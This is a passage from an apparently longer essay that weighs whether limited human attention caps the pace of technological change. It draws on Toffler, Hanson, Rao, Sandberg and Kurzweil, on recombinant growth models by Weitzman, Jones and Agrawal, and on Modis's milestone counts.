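The relative cap has the same kind of gap, because *d*, the time that a change needs, may not be fixed. If *d* halves every decade, the limit doubles every decade. Some measurements suggest that public topics now come and go faster.

The relative cap might show up in history as a rising flow of inventions with a constant effect on people's lives. Art Kleiner suggests something like this when he introduces Gordon in *The Case against Future Shock*, an extract from a book on forecasting. Kleiner thinks that the rate of change is increasing but that its impact on culture has arguably held steady since at least the Industrial Revolution. Gordon denies that change is getting faster. He points out that the first refrigerators reorganised kitchens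 and shopping and destroyed the ice-cutting trade, while a refrigerator that warns its owner about spoiling food has no comparable effect. If he is right, recent inventions may matter less than earlier ones, and no shortage of attention is needed to explain the steady impact.

### Whether change waits for people

A limit on what people can absorb slows technology only if technology cannot advance unless people keep up with it. Writers who agree that there is such a limit disagree about whether people have to keep up.

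The American writer Alvin Toffler argued in *Future Shock* (1970) that there are "discoverable limits" to how much change a person can absorb. He used "future shock" to mean the distress that follows when change overloads people's bodies and their ability to make decisions. He compared it to culture shock, except that the unfamiliar culture arrives at home and people cannot leave it.

Much of his evidence came from a scale that Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe built to measure change in a person's life. They asked thousands of people in the United States and Japan how much adjustment various events required. The death of a spouse scored 100 points, a house move 20 and a holiday 13. Rahe and the navy physician Ransom Arthur then gave a questionnaire about the past year to about 3,000 sailors on three cruisers about to leave San Diego. Over six months at sea, the 10 percent of men with the most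 change in their lives had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10 percent with the least.

That is evidence that change harms health, but not that there is a limit to how much change people can cope with. The researchers found more illness among men who had been through more change, but no level at which men stopped coping. The questionnaire also asked about deaths, debts and arguments with wives, and hardly at all about new technology. A third factor, such as drinking, may have caused both the unsettled lives and the poor health of some of the men.

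Toffler also drew on experiments that measure how much information a person can process per second. He illustrated them with a factory worker who presses a button whenever a red block passes on a conveyor belt. The worker does well at a moderate speed, but if the belt runs too fast he makes mistakes, gets irritable and finally gives up. If he has to watch for a yellow block followed by two reds and a green, he fails at a lower speed. This supports the premise that attention to one thing comes at the expense of another, but the experiments test one person over seconds, while the cap applies to a whole society over years. Toffler noted that people can process more by classifying information, so their limit depends partly on how well they have organised what they already know.

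He feared that society would keep accelerating change and push millions of people past what they could bear. In the terms used above, he saw *A*/*a* as a danger line that the number of changes could cross, not as a cap. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) also predicts that exponential pressure will exceed people's capacity to process change. It adds that much new technology competes to capture attention, which suggests that innovation can use up the attention people need to adapt to it.

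Half a century later, mass breakdown of the kind Toffler predicted is hard to identify. *Future Shock Revisited* (APF Compass, 2015) concludes that people are more adaptable and resilient than Toffler forecast. That may be right, or change may have slowed to a pace people could manage.

The economist Robin Hanson takes the second view in *Assimilated Futures*, a blog post that predates his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He calls it "backwards" to worry that technology will change faster than society can adapt, because society's ability to adapt is one of the main limits on how fast it adopts technology. If people cannot work out what to do with a device, they do not buy it, and its makers go bankrupt or simplify it. On this account, future shock is rare because people do not adopt the things that would cause it.

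Hanson calls adaptation "one of the main constraints" and gives no number, which is a weaker claim than saying there is a cap. His claim is most convincing when the people who have to adapt also choose the technology. A family can decline to buy a confusing appliance, but a clerk cannot refuse the software that replaces half the office. One reader replied to Hanson that generals could use the atomic bomb without waiting for the norms of warfare to catch up. So adaptation limits what people adopt for themselves, as Hanson thinks, but technology that others adopt can still overwhelm them, as Toffler feared.

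### Making new things easy

Hanson was responding to Venkatesh Rao's essay *Welcome to the Future Nauseous* (2012), about why the future never seems to arrive. Rao argues that designers, marketers and ordinary habit turn each new thing into something people already know. He calls the result a "manufactured normalcy field".

Rao's main example is air travel. A jet flies at 500 miles an hour and could climb and bank sharply enough to alarm its passengers, but airlines strictly limit both movements. Passengers feel only what their ancestors could have felt on a fast chariot or a boat, and they learn little that railway passengers did not already know. In the same way, people understood the web as a collection of documents and the smartphone as a phone, though it is a handheld computer. According to Rao, successful products barely change the user's experience, however much the underlying technology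 has changed. Google Wave, a messaging tool that required people to learn a new way of communicating, failed.

If Rao is right, *a* depends on how many habits a technology disturbs and has little to do with technical performance. Engineers could make a machine a thousand times better without using any more of the attention budget. This supports Hanson's claim that technologies must fit what people can handle, but it weakens the cap, because much technology can fit.

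The argument also makes it harder to say what counts as a change. Rao writes that air travel has still not "arrived" psychologically after a century, yet aircraft have altered wars, migration and the spread of disease. A measure of change that leaves out aircraft because passengers feel comfortable measures only experience.

The programmer Ian Lance Taylor states the limit more directly in *Singularity, Schmingularity* (2006). He believes people can handle only so much complexity. They resist what they do not understand and do not widely adopt new things until they are familiar with them, and established interests resist too. He thought this would hold back technological change even if true artificial intelligence arrived. He also saw no reason to expect such intelligence soon. That view now looks mistaken, but his point about people does not depend on it.

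However, Taylor supplies a good objection to his own limit. He had recently bought a child's plastic swimming pool. Producing and selling it took oil wells, a factory (probably in China), a chain of shippers and an electronic cash register, each with its own specialists. He did not need to understand any of this, because the shop hid it behind a simple transaction. He expects life to get more complicated and people to keep finding ways to hide the complexity. If they can, a limit on how much complexity each person can handle need not limit how much a society contains.

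The blogger carlosd goes further in *Exponential yet manageable*, arguing that progress can be exponential forever without overwhelming anyone. Faster shipping and faster computers require no effort from the people who benefit. Other improvements require only the kind of adjustment people make without thinking on an unfamiliar staircase. One person may spend years making something that millions can use within moments. On this view, renewing a driving licence can cause more distress than a year of technical progress.

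The reply to this objection is that *a* has to keep falling, and much of *a* is work that a good interface does not remove. A new pill is as easy to swallow as an old one, but somebody still has to find out whether it is safe, and the patient has to decide whether to trust that person. Telepolis mentions one proposed remedy, relying on experts whose past advice has proved wise. That saves everyone else time but gives the work to the experts, whose hours are limited too. The economist Martin Weitzman built a growth model around a bottleneck of that kind. Good design probably removes any low cap on useful improvements, but nobody has shown that it makes the work of judging them fall exponentially.

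### Specialists, bystanders and larger populations

Most new technologies never need everyone's attention. Passengers can fly without learning to pilot a plane, for example, and Rao calls this kind of specialisation the way the future arrives. Suppose a new scanning method takes 20 hours from each of 10,000 radiologists, or 200,000 hours. A society with 52 billion hours a year could absorb 260,000 changes of that size annually. A reader of Hanson's post similarly argued that part of society can adapt faster than the rest, and that if that part is a large enough market, development can go on without the others.

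A defender of the cap can answer that the radiologists have passed a much lower threshold than the one in the original argument. Each of them still has a personal limit. If a society has a thousand specialised fields and each takes in ten major changes a year, the society takes in ten thousand, but each person faces at most the ten in their own field plus any that spill over from others. Spillovers can be large, since a hospital that buys the new scanner must also involve its purchasing office, its computer staff and the insurers. Specialisation therefore rules out a low cap on the number of changes in a society, but it doesn't remove the cap on how many one person can follow.

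Adding people works much the same way. Twice as many people have twice as many hours, so the absolute cap doubles. If every person followed ten new things a year and no two people followed the same ones, eight billion people could follow eighty billion. But each person's life would change no faster than before, and people would have little in common to talk about. Changes that require a shared decision gain least from extra people, because everyone involved has to attend to the same question.

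Another objection is that some changes affect people who never notice them. Rao's example is obesity. Cheap, abundant food arrived before anyone knew that many people could not cope with it, and specialists cannot solve the problem for them because people have to control their own eating. Lead in petrol harmed children whose parents had never heard of it, and clean water has saved people who never thought about the waterworks.

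The defender might say that such things become significant only when somebody recognises them. But then the number of significant changes depends on how observant people are, and a society that stopped looking would appear to stop changing. The defender might also say that someone always has to pay attention, such as the engineers at the waterworks. That is true, but a few hundred engineers can serve millions of people. If changes count as significant because of their effect on people's lives, the argument's first premise is false and attention sets no general cap. These examples do not rule out a cap on the changes that people notice and understand.

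### Processes too fast to follow

Machines can also make changes faster than anyone can attend to them. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), the philosopher Anders Sandberg examines what happens when computers speed up and people do not. His clearest example is share trading, where automated trading delays fell from about a second around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010. An advantage of one millisecond may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and human traders cannot compete.

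Nobody follows individual trades at that speed, but the trades can add up to events that people care about. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur War of forty years earlier. Oil prices jumped, apparently because trading programs treated the tweet as current news. Checking the story would have taken too long, and once the price was moving, acting only on the truth was no longer profitable. Sandberg also describes extreme price movements that begin and end before a person could react.

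He worries most about processes that move faster than the people who are supposed to control them or decide what they are for. Automatic circuit breakers, which halt a market under set conditions, partly solve this problem, but they stop only the kinds of trouble that somebody described in advance. Nuclear missiles pose the same problem even though they don't require millisecond decisions. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, roughly enough for a telephone call between leaders, but only about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi.

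Sandberg thinks that people, organisations and software have a "change budget", the amount of change they can absorb without losing their identity. A company that transforms itself over twenty years may remain recognisably the same company, while the same transformation in a month might destroy it. Like Toffler, he thinks fast change can exhaust this budget, but nothing in his account makes the change stop when that happens.

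Where people do remain part of a process, they can slow it down severely. Sandberg notes that the slowest participant sets the speed of an interaction. *The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware*, an article on how people and computers work together, contrasts the geometric growth of computing with the lack of growth in human performance. It applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about tasks that only partly speed up. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a task takes, and machines do the rest *k* times faster than before, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

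1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

If the human part of a task takes 10 percent of the time and machines become a thousand times faster at the rest, the whole task becomes 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast machines would make it only ten times faster.

This defends the cap much better than a general appeal to human limits, because it shows exactly how slow people hold back fast machines. But it also shows how much anyone could gain by removing the people. Sandberg expects fast systems to deal mostly with each other and to limit their contact with humans. This has largely happened in finance. Governments can resist it, for instance by requiring delays in stock markets to prevent high-frequency trading. Where people are easy to bypass, a limit based on their attention may last only as long as someone enforces it.

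### A thousand faster scientists

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil asked whether technological progress could speed up indefinitely, and whether people would eventually be unable to think fast enough to keep up. His answer to the second question, for unenhanced humans, was "clearly so".

He then asked what a thousand scientists could accomplish if mostly non-biological brains made each of them a thousand times more intelligent than scientists today and able to think a thousand times faster. For them, one year would be like a millennium. They would first invent ways to become even more intelligent, since their intelligence would no longer have a fixed capacity. Once they were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress at today's rate, which is arithmetically right, since a million hours is 114 years.

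That arithmetic uses only their speed. In hours of thought, a thousand scientists working a thousand times faster equal a million ordinary ones, and the world already has several million researchers. But the faster scientists could do much more work in sequence. If each discovery depends on the last and takes a year to make at ordinary speed, a million people can make only one in a year, while one person who thinks a thousand times faster might make a thousand. Kurzweil also relies on the extra intelligence to produce ideas that no number of ordinary scientists would have, which is plausible but impossible to include in the calculation.

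His answer works against the absolute cap if its assumptions hold, because that cap depends on a limit on *A* and he proposes adding minds whose capacity can keep growing. It also overcomes the relative cap if changes are counted per calendar year. Suppose a change still needs 5 percent of attention for two years, as the people concerned experience them, to be significant. Minds running a thousand times faster experience two years in about seventeen and a half hours, so the limit rises from ten changes per calendar year to ten thousand.

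For the scientists themselves, nothing has sped up, because they still meet ten significant changes in each year they live through. Sandberg observes that if everything became faster equally, there would be no change, because people notice speed only by comparing one process with another. Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), therefore discusses the singularity from the outside and from the inside separately. An outside observer using an ordinary calendar would see Kurzweil's millennium in a year.

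The people outside are the unenhanced humans for whom Kurzweil has already conceded the point. If each change took 5 percent of their attention for two years, they could still take up only ten of the ten thousand changes a year. So he refutes a cap on technological change in general but concedes one for a society of human beings as they are now. He would add that such a society will not last, because people will merge with their technology, but that forecast does not show that unenhanced people could follow the changes.

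Even with this concession, the other 9,990 changes could still harm ordinary people. Kurzweil wrote that progress would "rupture our ability to follow it" and get out of human control. He also expected the superior intelligences to look like "transcendent servants" to biological humans, and to satisfy human wishes with a trivial part of their power. People might then be cured of their diseases as easily as they now take a pill, but they would be relying on minds whose work they could not check.

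If humans insisted on checking the research, their own speed would matter again. Suppose human approval took up only 1 percent of a typical research project's time. Under Amdahl's law, scientists who did everything else a thousand times faster would finish such projects about 91 times faster. Doing everything else a million times faster would raise that only to about 100 times.

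## Growth models where ideas outrun the capacity to process them

In Martin Weitzman's growth model, a bottleneck like the human checking of machine research limits the whole economy. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), he compared research to an agricultural station that develops new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. Each new variety can be crossed again, so the station soon has far more possible crosses than it can grow. Weitzman argued that the ultimate limits to growth lie less in thinking up new ideas than in processing them into usable form.

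Models of this kind measure change by the number of useful ideas or by economic output. Neither shows directly how different people's lives become.

### From a hundred ideas to an explosion

Weitzman's example was Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tried combining thousands of materials with the rest of the bulb before he found one that worked. The finished bulb then became a component of other inventions, such as desk lamps and headlights.

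The economist Matt Clancy gives a numerical example of this process in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of the pairs are useful, testing them all adds 49 ideas and brings the stock to 149. Those 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, 6,076 of them new, and testing the new ones brings the stock to about 210. The table continues the calculation, first with no limit on testing and then with two different limits.

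| Round | Ideas if researchers test every new pair | Ideas if they test 50 pairs per idea in stock | Ideas if they test at most 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| 2 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 3 | 319 | 315 | 310 |
| 4 | 607 | 473 | 410 |
| 5 | 1,939 | 709 | 510 |
| 6 | 18,889 | 1,063 | 610 |
| 7 | 1.8 million | 1,595 | 710 |

Without a limit on the capacity to process ideas, growth becomes explosive because each new idea can be combined with every existing one. If about one in a hundred combinations is useful, a new idea leads to about two more useful ideas when there are 200 existing ideas, and about twenty when there are 2,000.

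But the explosion needs a large enough starting stock of ideas. Fifty ideas make 1,225 pairs, which yield about twelve useful new ideas, but each of the twelve leads on average to less than one more, so the stock levels off at about 90. Clancy mentions a 2019 paper by Roger Koppl and colleagues, who argue that people's random tinkering made an industrial revolution inevitable somewhere. In Clancy's simpler example, it is inevitable only if people start with more than about fifty ideas or can retry pairs that failed.

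Testing also costs money. Clancy supposes that each test costs $1 million, so the whole US economy of 2020, at $21 trillion, could pay for 21 million tests a year. That easily covers the 1.7 million new pairs in round six, but round seven has more than 150 million.

If researchers can never test more than 10,000 pairs per round, they add 100 ideas per round from the third round on, so growth becomes linear and the growth rate falls from 48 percent in round three to 11 percent in round ten. By then they have more than 400,000 untested pairs, enough for over forty rounds of testing, and the backlog is still growing.

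If each useful idea instead earns enough to pay for 50 tests per round, those tests yield half a new idea on average. The stock of ideas then grows exponentially, by 50 percent per round, for as long as the pattern lasts. The number of untested pairs does not affect this growth. Weitzman's economy behaves the same way because its capacity to process ideas grows with its output.

### Weitzman's equations

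Let A be the stock of useful ideas (not the attention budget) and C(A) = A(A − 1)/2 the number of pairs they make. The number of new pairs in period t is

H(t) = C(A(t)) − C(A(t − 1)).

Let J be the resources that society spends on developing these pairs, and π the chance that a pair turns out to be useful. The chance rises with spending per pair, J/H, so the number of useful new ideas is

ΔA = H × π(J/H).

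If π were constant, the stock could grow at an ever faster percentage rate, as Privileggi (2010) explains in a restatement of the model. Weitzman instead assumes that society spends a fixed share *s* of its output Y on research, so J = sY. The number of pairs eventually outgrows output, and spending per pair falls towards zero. For very small spending, the chance of success is roughly proportional to it, π ≈ π′(0) × J/H, where π′(0) is the slope of π at zero. Then

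ΔA ≈ H × π′(0) × J/H = π′(0)sY.

The number of pairs, H, cancels out. Once society has more pairs than it can properly develop, doubling H halves the spending on each pair and leaves the total number of useful ideas unchanged.

To find the long-run growth rate, write output as Y = F(K, AL), where K is capital and L is a constant amount of labour. Doubling both K and AL doubles output. If society also invests a fixed share *sₖ* of output in capital, then ideas, capital and output all end up growing at the same constant rate. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, give Weitzman's result as

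g = F(sₖ, sLπ′(0)).

In a standard version of F, where capital earns a third of income, doubling the share of output that goes to research raises the growth rate by 59 percent. An economy growing at 2 percent a year would speed up to about 3.2 percent and stay at that rate.

Tsur and Zemel also let society choose how much to spend on research. In the long run the best share is constant, as Weitzman had assumed, but early on it can be best to spend nothing or as much as possible. If an economy starts with too little capital, sustained research is never worthwhile and the economy stagnates.

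Limited processing capacity limits the growth rate in Weitzman's model, but not the number of ideas or the size of the economy. The argument from finite attention leads to a cap because hours of attention grow slowly or not at all, like the fixed 10,000 tests. Weitzman avoids the cap by letting society buy more processing as it gets richer.

His result also rests on the strong assumption that a dollar of research stays equally productive. Clancy notes that growth can stop if combining ideas gets steadily harder, and can become infinite if it gets easier. The evidence is mixed. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) cites Robert Gordon's estimates of growth in US total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. It averaged 1.89 percent a year between 1920 and 1970 but only 0.40 percent between 2004 and 2014, even though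 the number of researchers had grown exponentially. That suggests research was getting less productive. But EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues that used more than four decades of data on firms. They found that firms were, if anything, getting more ideas per research dollar, and that turning those ideas into growth had not become harder.

### The best of 2^N recipes

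Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, finds it "somewhat disappointing and puzzling" that combinations hardly affect the growth rate in Weitzman's model. Jones focuses on how good the best idea is rather than how many useful ideas there are. As Clancy puts it, a light bulb matters mainly because it is better than a candle, rather than because it adds a second source of light.

Suppose there are N ingredients, and a recipe can include or leave out each one, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Most are bad, and Jones repeats the economist George Akerlof's remark that they are like chicken ice cream. Each recipe has a random productivity, and the economy uses only the best one researchers have found.

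In the simplest case, productivity follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that a recipe scores above x is e^(−x). Among K recipes, the expected number above x is Ke^(−x), which equals one when x = ln K. The best recipe therefore scores about ln K. If researchers evaluate all 2^N recipes, it scores about

ln(2^N) = N ln 2 ≈ 0.69N.

The best score is proportional to the number of ingredients. To double it, researchers have to square the number of recipes they evaluate. The table compares two societies. Every decade, one doubles its ingredients and evaluates every recipe they can make, while the other only doubles the number of recipes it evaluates.

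| Decade | Recipes, if ingredients double | Best score | Recipes, if only evaluations double | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 (10 ingredients) | 6.9 | 1,024 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 million (20) | 13.9 | 2,048 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 trillion (40) | 27.7 | 4,096 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ (80) | 55.5 | 8,192 | 9.0 |

The first society's best score doubles every decade. The second society's best score rises by only about 0.7 per decade, so its progress is linear even though its capacity to evaluate recipes grows exponentially. Good recipes become exponentially rarer as the standard rises, so the best score can grow exponentially only if the number of trials grows combinatorially.

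These results depend heavily on how rare very good recipes are. With a normal distribution, productivity still grows exponentially, but at half the rate at which ingredients grow. With a lognormal distribution, in which extremely good recipes are more common, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. With a Gompertz distribution, in which they are rarer than in a normal distribution, productivity grows only linearly, even with combinatorial evaluation. Nobody has measured which distribution describes untried recipes.

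The obvious difficulty is evaluating all the recipes. Adding a 41st ingredient creates 1.1 trillion new ones, and a person evaluating one per second would need about 35,000 years. Jones replies that researchers can dismiss most recipes immediately, much as chess grandmasters find strong moves without examining every line. He also points out that few recipes are better than the best so far. The chance that a new recipe beats all K earlier ones is about 1/K, just as record temperatures become rarer the longer temperatures have been measured. In the simplest version of his model, each researcher finds a constant number of these improvements per year, which seems manageable.

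But researchers have to find those improvements first. Clancy observes that growth in Jones's model depends on researchers sorting through the recipes with almost no effort and using significant resources only on the promising ones. If considering each recipe takes some resources, exponentially growing resources cannot keep up with the number of recipes, and progress slows. Exponential growth therefore requires researchers to ignore an ever larger share of the recipes without missing the best ones.

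Jones compares his model with US patent data. In an earlier model by Samuel Kortum, each new idea raises productivity by a constant percentage on average, so steady growth needs only a steady flow of ideas. That seemed to fit the evidence when US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but by 2019 the US patent office was granting 390,000 a year, including those to foreigners. Legal changes explain part of the rise, but by one estimate the number of "breakthrough" patents, those that differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, also rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century.

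Economic growth did not speed up to match. Jones infers that typical improvements have become smaller in percentage terms, so it takes more of them to sustain the same growth. In his model, significant changes become more and more frequent if they include any improvement on the best existing method, but arrive at a constant rate if each must raise productivity by 10 percent.

### When machines do the evaluating

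Faster testing helps little if machines have to try every recipe. A machine that evaluates a billion recipes per second would take 18 minutes to test the recipes added by the 41st ingredient, but 38 million years to test those added by the 81st. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time. AI therefore has to get better at choosing which recipes to test.

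Agrawal and colleagues modelled that ability. Let k be the number of ideas that a researcher can draw on, so that the number of possible combinations is Z = 2^k. Each researcher's rate of discovery is proportional to

(Z^θ − 1)/θ.

The parameter θ measures how well researchers can turn a larger set of combinations into more discoveries. As θ approaches zero, the expression approaches ln Z, or 0.69k, so discoveries become proportional to k, the number of ideas a researcher can use. In that case, doubling k from 40 to 80 doubles discoveries. If θ is 0.1, the same doubling multiplies them by 17.

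With θ fixed at any positive value, the growth rate eventually rises without limit. Agrawal and colleagues instead assume that θ falls to zero as knowledge accumulates, because the number of combinations will eventually overwhelm any AI. Under that assumption, better AI speeds up growth temporarily but does not change the long-run rate. Clancy illustrates their reasoning by noting that just 266 ideas can be combined in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe.

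The size of the search space does not settle whether AI will hit a limit, though, because an AI that understands chemistry can rule out whole classes of molecules without examining each one. Agrawal and colleagues also say they like their assumption partly because it avoids unlimited growth rates, which would break any reasonable growth model. The steady long-run growth in their model is therefore an assumption about AI and is not evidence that AI will hit a limit.

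There is a second way for AI to affect growth in their model. Each researcher can reach A^φ of the world's A ideas, where φ is less than one. Good search tools raise φ by making relevant work easier to find. In the long run, knowledge and income per person grow at the rate

λn/(1 − φ),

where n is population growth and λ is below one when researchers duplicate each other's work. With n at 1 percent and no duplication, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.75 raises long-run growth from 2 to 4 percent a year. If the population stops growing, however, the long-run growth rate falls to zero.

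### The case for an explosion

That dependence on population disappears if machines can do everything researchers do. Even when θ is zero, the stock of knowledge in this kind of model grows according to

dA/dt = cR^λA^φ,

where R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. Human researchers multiply slowly. But if better technology raises output, and output pays for more machine researchers, R can grow in proportion to A. The equation then becomes dA/dt = c′A^(λ+φ), where c′ is another constant. If λ + φ is more than one, growth is hyperbolic and A reaches infinity at a finite date. With λ at 0.7 and φ at 0.5, for example, the power is 1.2.

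This is the strongest economic argument for explosive growth because the machines don't need unusual insight. They only have to replace human researchers completely and get cheaper as technology improves. But if λ + φ is less than one, growth slows down even with full automation, because duplication and limited access to knowledge outweigh the extra researchers. Even if growth does accelerate, no real economy could follow the hyperbola to infinity.

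### The case for the slowest human step

Machines may also fail to replace people in some essential part of the work. Suppose every innovation needs a design from a machine and an approval from a person. If designs multiply without limit while approvals grow by 1 percent a year, finished innovations will eventually grow by only 1 percent a year.

Economists have applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which growth ultimately depends on goods that are essential but hard to improve. They also cite William Nordhaus, who concluded in 2015 that rapid progress in computing was highly unlikely to cause an economic singularity, because the products of computing did not substitute well enough for everything else. His evidence came from a time when computers could do far less of people's work than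 they can now.

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, looks for the slow steps in research, which he divides into choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a candidate and testing it. In drug discovery, AI can screen billions of candidate molecules, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. In chip design, AI lays out circuits in hours instead of months, but manufacturers still have to make the chips and test their reliability. Software can be tested on computers too, so an AI can go through all four stages thousands of times without any physical work. Oettl cites an estimate that AI's capability on software tasks was doubling about every four months.

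Oettl says that a bottleneck at any of the four stages of research constrains the rest, but his formula does not produce this kind of bottleneck. It multiplies the productivities of the stages, so if design became a thousand times more productive and nothing else changed, research as a whole would also become a thousand times more productive. For testing to hold back design, there must be a limit on how many designs can be tested.

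Choosing better candidates to test can bring large gains even when the number of tests is fixed. If a laboratory can test 100 candidates a year and one in a hundred works, it has one success a year. If an AI chooses candidates well enough that one in ten works, the laboratory has ten. Better selection can raise this to at most 100 a year, when every candidate works. After that, only more testing or more valuable candidates would help. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *Superhuman Science*, find that better prediction can either increase or decrease the demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation. It avoids tests on candidates that would have failed, but it can also make more projects worth trying.

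A human bottleneck is therefore compatible with a period of very fast growth. Under Amdahl's law, if human work takes up 10 percent of research time, faster machines can make research at most ten times faster. A tenfold rise over ten years is 26 percent a year, which people living through it might well call an explosion. If machines then take over half of the human work, cutting it from 10 to 5 percent of the original time, the maximum gain rises from ten times to twenty. Research could keep speeding up for a long time in this way while people still did something essential.

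Oettl expects human judgement to remain indispensable, "at least for now". He describes a 2026 model, written with Agrawal and McHale, which assumes that AI can assist workers but not replace them. People limit the gains in the model because of that assumption. The argument that some steps will continue to need people is stronger in medicine, where trials need patients and time, than in software, where AI can already run the tests.

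### Processing capacity and public attention

The capacity that limits growth in these models is much broader than public attention. In Weitzman's model, it is everything that research spending can buy, including laboratories, test plots, computers and skilled staff. In Jones's model, it is researchers' work. A company that needs more of either can hire people or buy equipment, but it cannot increase the number of hours its customers have each day.

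The models also leave out most of what happens after research succeeds. In the version Privileggi describes, firms receive new knowledge immediately and for free. Nobody has to hear about it, decide whether to trust it or learn to use it. The models can show that an endless supply of possible ideas does not by itself make growth explode, and that growth can continue without limit if processing capacity keeps growing. Because they omit these steps, they cannot show whether the public could follow the result. They are also of little use for predicting dates. Teng, an economist who studies the recombination of ideas, calls the empirical evidence on combinatorial growth thin.

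If the number of useful ideas in Weitzman's model grew by 2 percent a year, then after two centuries about 52 times as many new ones would arrive each year as at the start. The economy could keep growing even if almost nobody had heard of most of these ideas.

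## Counts of milestones in history

A milestone study lists the great events of history, measures the gaps between them and fits a curve to the gaps. It counts only events that somebody remembered and thought important, unlike a growth model, which can include ideas that nobody has heard of. The pace of change is then the number of important events per century, as judged by the person who compiled the list.

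### Kurzweil's chart and Modis's list

Kurzweil put a chart of this kind near the beginning of *The Singularity Is Near*. It covers turning points from the early universe to the internet and plots how long ago each one happened against the time until the next, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between turning points shrink from billions of years to a few decades.

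In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), Theodore Modis, the physicist whose list Kurzweil used, explains how he collected the data and argues that they point to a slowdown. He combined 15 timelines, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" and a list by the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, for a total of 302 events. Many fell close together, so Modis grouped them into 28 clusters and treated each as one milestone. The latest, dated 1995, combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome. The one before it, from about 1950, includes the transistor, DNA, nuclear energy and the Second World War.

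Modis admits that some of the data are weak. Only twelve of the timelines were independent. He had to add the dates to one himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

Part of Kurzweil's straight line is also unavoidable. If something happened a thousand years ago, the wait for the next event cannot have been longer than a thousand years, so recent events can only be followed by short waits. On average, each of Modis's milestones is about 2.2 times closer to the year 2000 than the one before. Picking about three events from every tenfold stretch of time, such as 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, would produce much the same line even if great events had happened at a steady pace.

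### An exponential and a bell curve

Modis converts the gaps into amounts of change with a formula:

importance = change introduced × time until the next milestone.

Modis assumes that all the milestones are equally important. The change that each one introduced is then inversely proportional to the wait until the next, so a milestone followed by a 50-year wait counts as bringing twice as much change as one followed by a 100-year wait. He first expected the milestone after the internet in 2033 and later decided that it had come in 2023. That raised the internet's contribution by more than a third, although nothing about the internet had changed.

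He then fitted two curves to the amounts of change, an exponential and a bell curve. The bell curve describes how fast an S-curve rises, and it peaks when the S-curve is halfway to its ceiling. He plotted both against the number of the milestone, not the calendar year. On the exponential, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the last, so each wait is 2.1 times shorter. Like the halving gaps between inventions, these waits add up to a finite time, so an exponential in milestones is a hyperbola in years. By the figures Modis gives, infinitely many milestones would have occurred by about 2021. He puts the end slightly later, with a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that.

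| Milestone | Date on the exponential | Date on the S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

The S-curve fitted the past slightly better, but Modis called this a weak argument, so he needs another reason to expect a peak. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) takes one from physics. Coffee is easy to describe when the cream rests on top and when it is fully mixed in, but the swirls in between are complicated. If society also moves from order towards disorder, its complexity should rise, peak and fall. But people keep adding new things to society, which has no equivalent in the coffee example, and the analogy gives no date for the peak.

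### The test of 2025

Modis's 2012 chapter contains an unusually clear test of the exponential pattern. If the pattern were right, 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century. His list has three for that century, dated to about 1900, 1950 and 1995, so the pattern implies at least four in 2025.

The milestones expected in 2025 did not appear. Modis's later lists contain none for that year, and it is hard to name four events from it that rank with electricity, nuclear energy and the internet. The exponential trend had already been failing. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2020) reported that the trend had required milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had appeared.

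However, this curve is much steeper than the one Kurzweil proposed for the overall rate of progress. If that rate doubles every ten years, the year 2025 alone should have produced about 40 percent as much progress as the twentieth century, or roughly one milestone. A fairer test is the whole period from 2000 to 2025, which should have produced about 14 milestones, but Modis counts one. Kurzweil's rate therefore fails too, provided that a list like this could include 14 milestones from 25 years.

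Modis's method could easily miss a moderate acceleration in technological change. It merges events that lie close together, so four great inventions in one year would count as a single cluster. His definition of importance also favours milestones that go a long time without a successor. The internet had 28 years before the next milestone, so one with only six days would have to cause about 1,700 times as much change to rank equally. The method does rule out the runaway curve, because the milestones expected in 2025 are missing.

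The S-curve did not predict well either. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, ten years earlier than the S-curve had predicted. This newer study covers only human history and has 14 milestones, starting with the control of fire. Modis distilled them from 128 events, 25 of which came from ChatGPT. He also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates, and the article credits two of them with suggesting a milestone or two.

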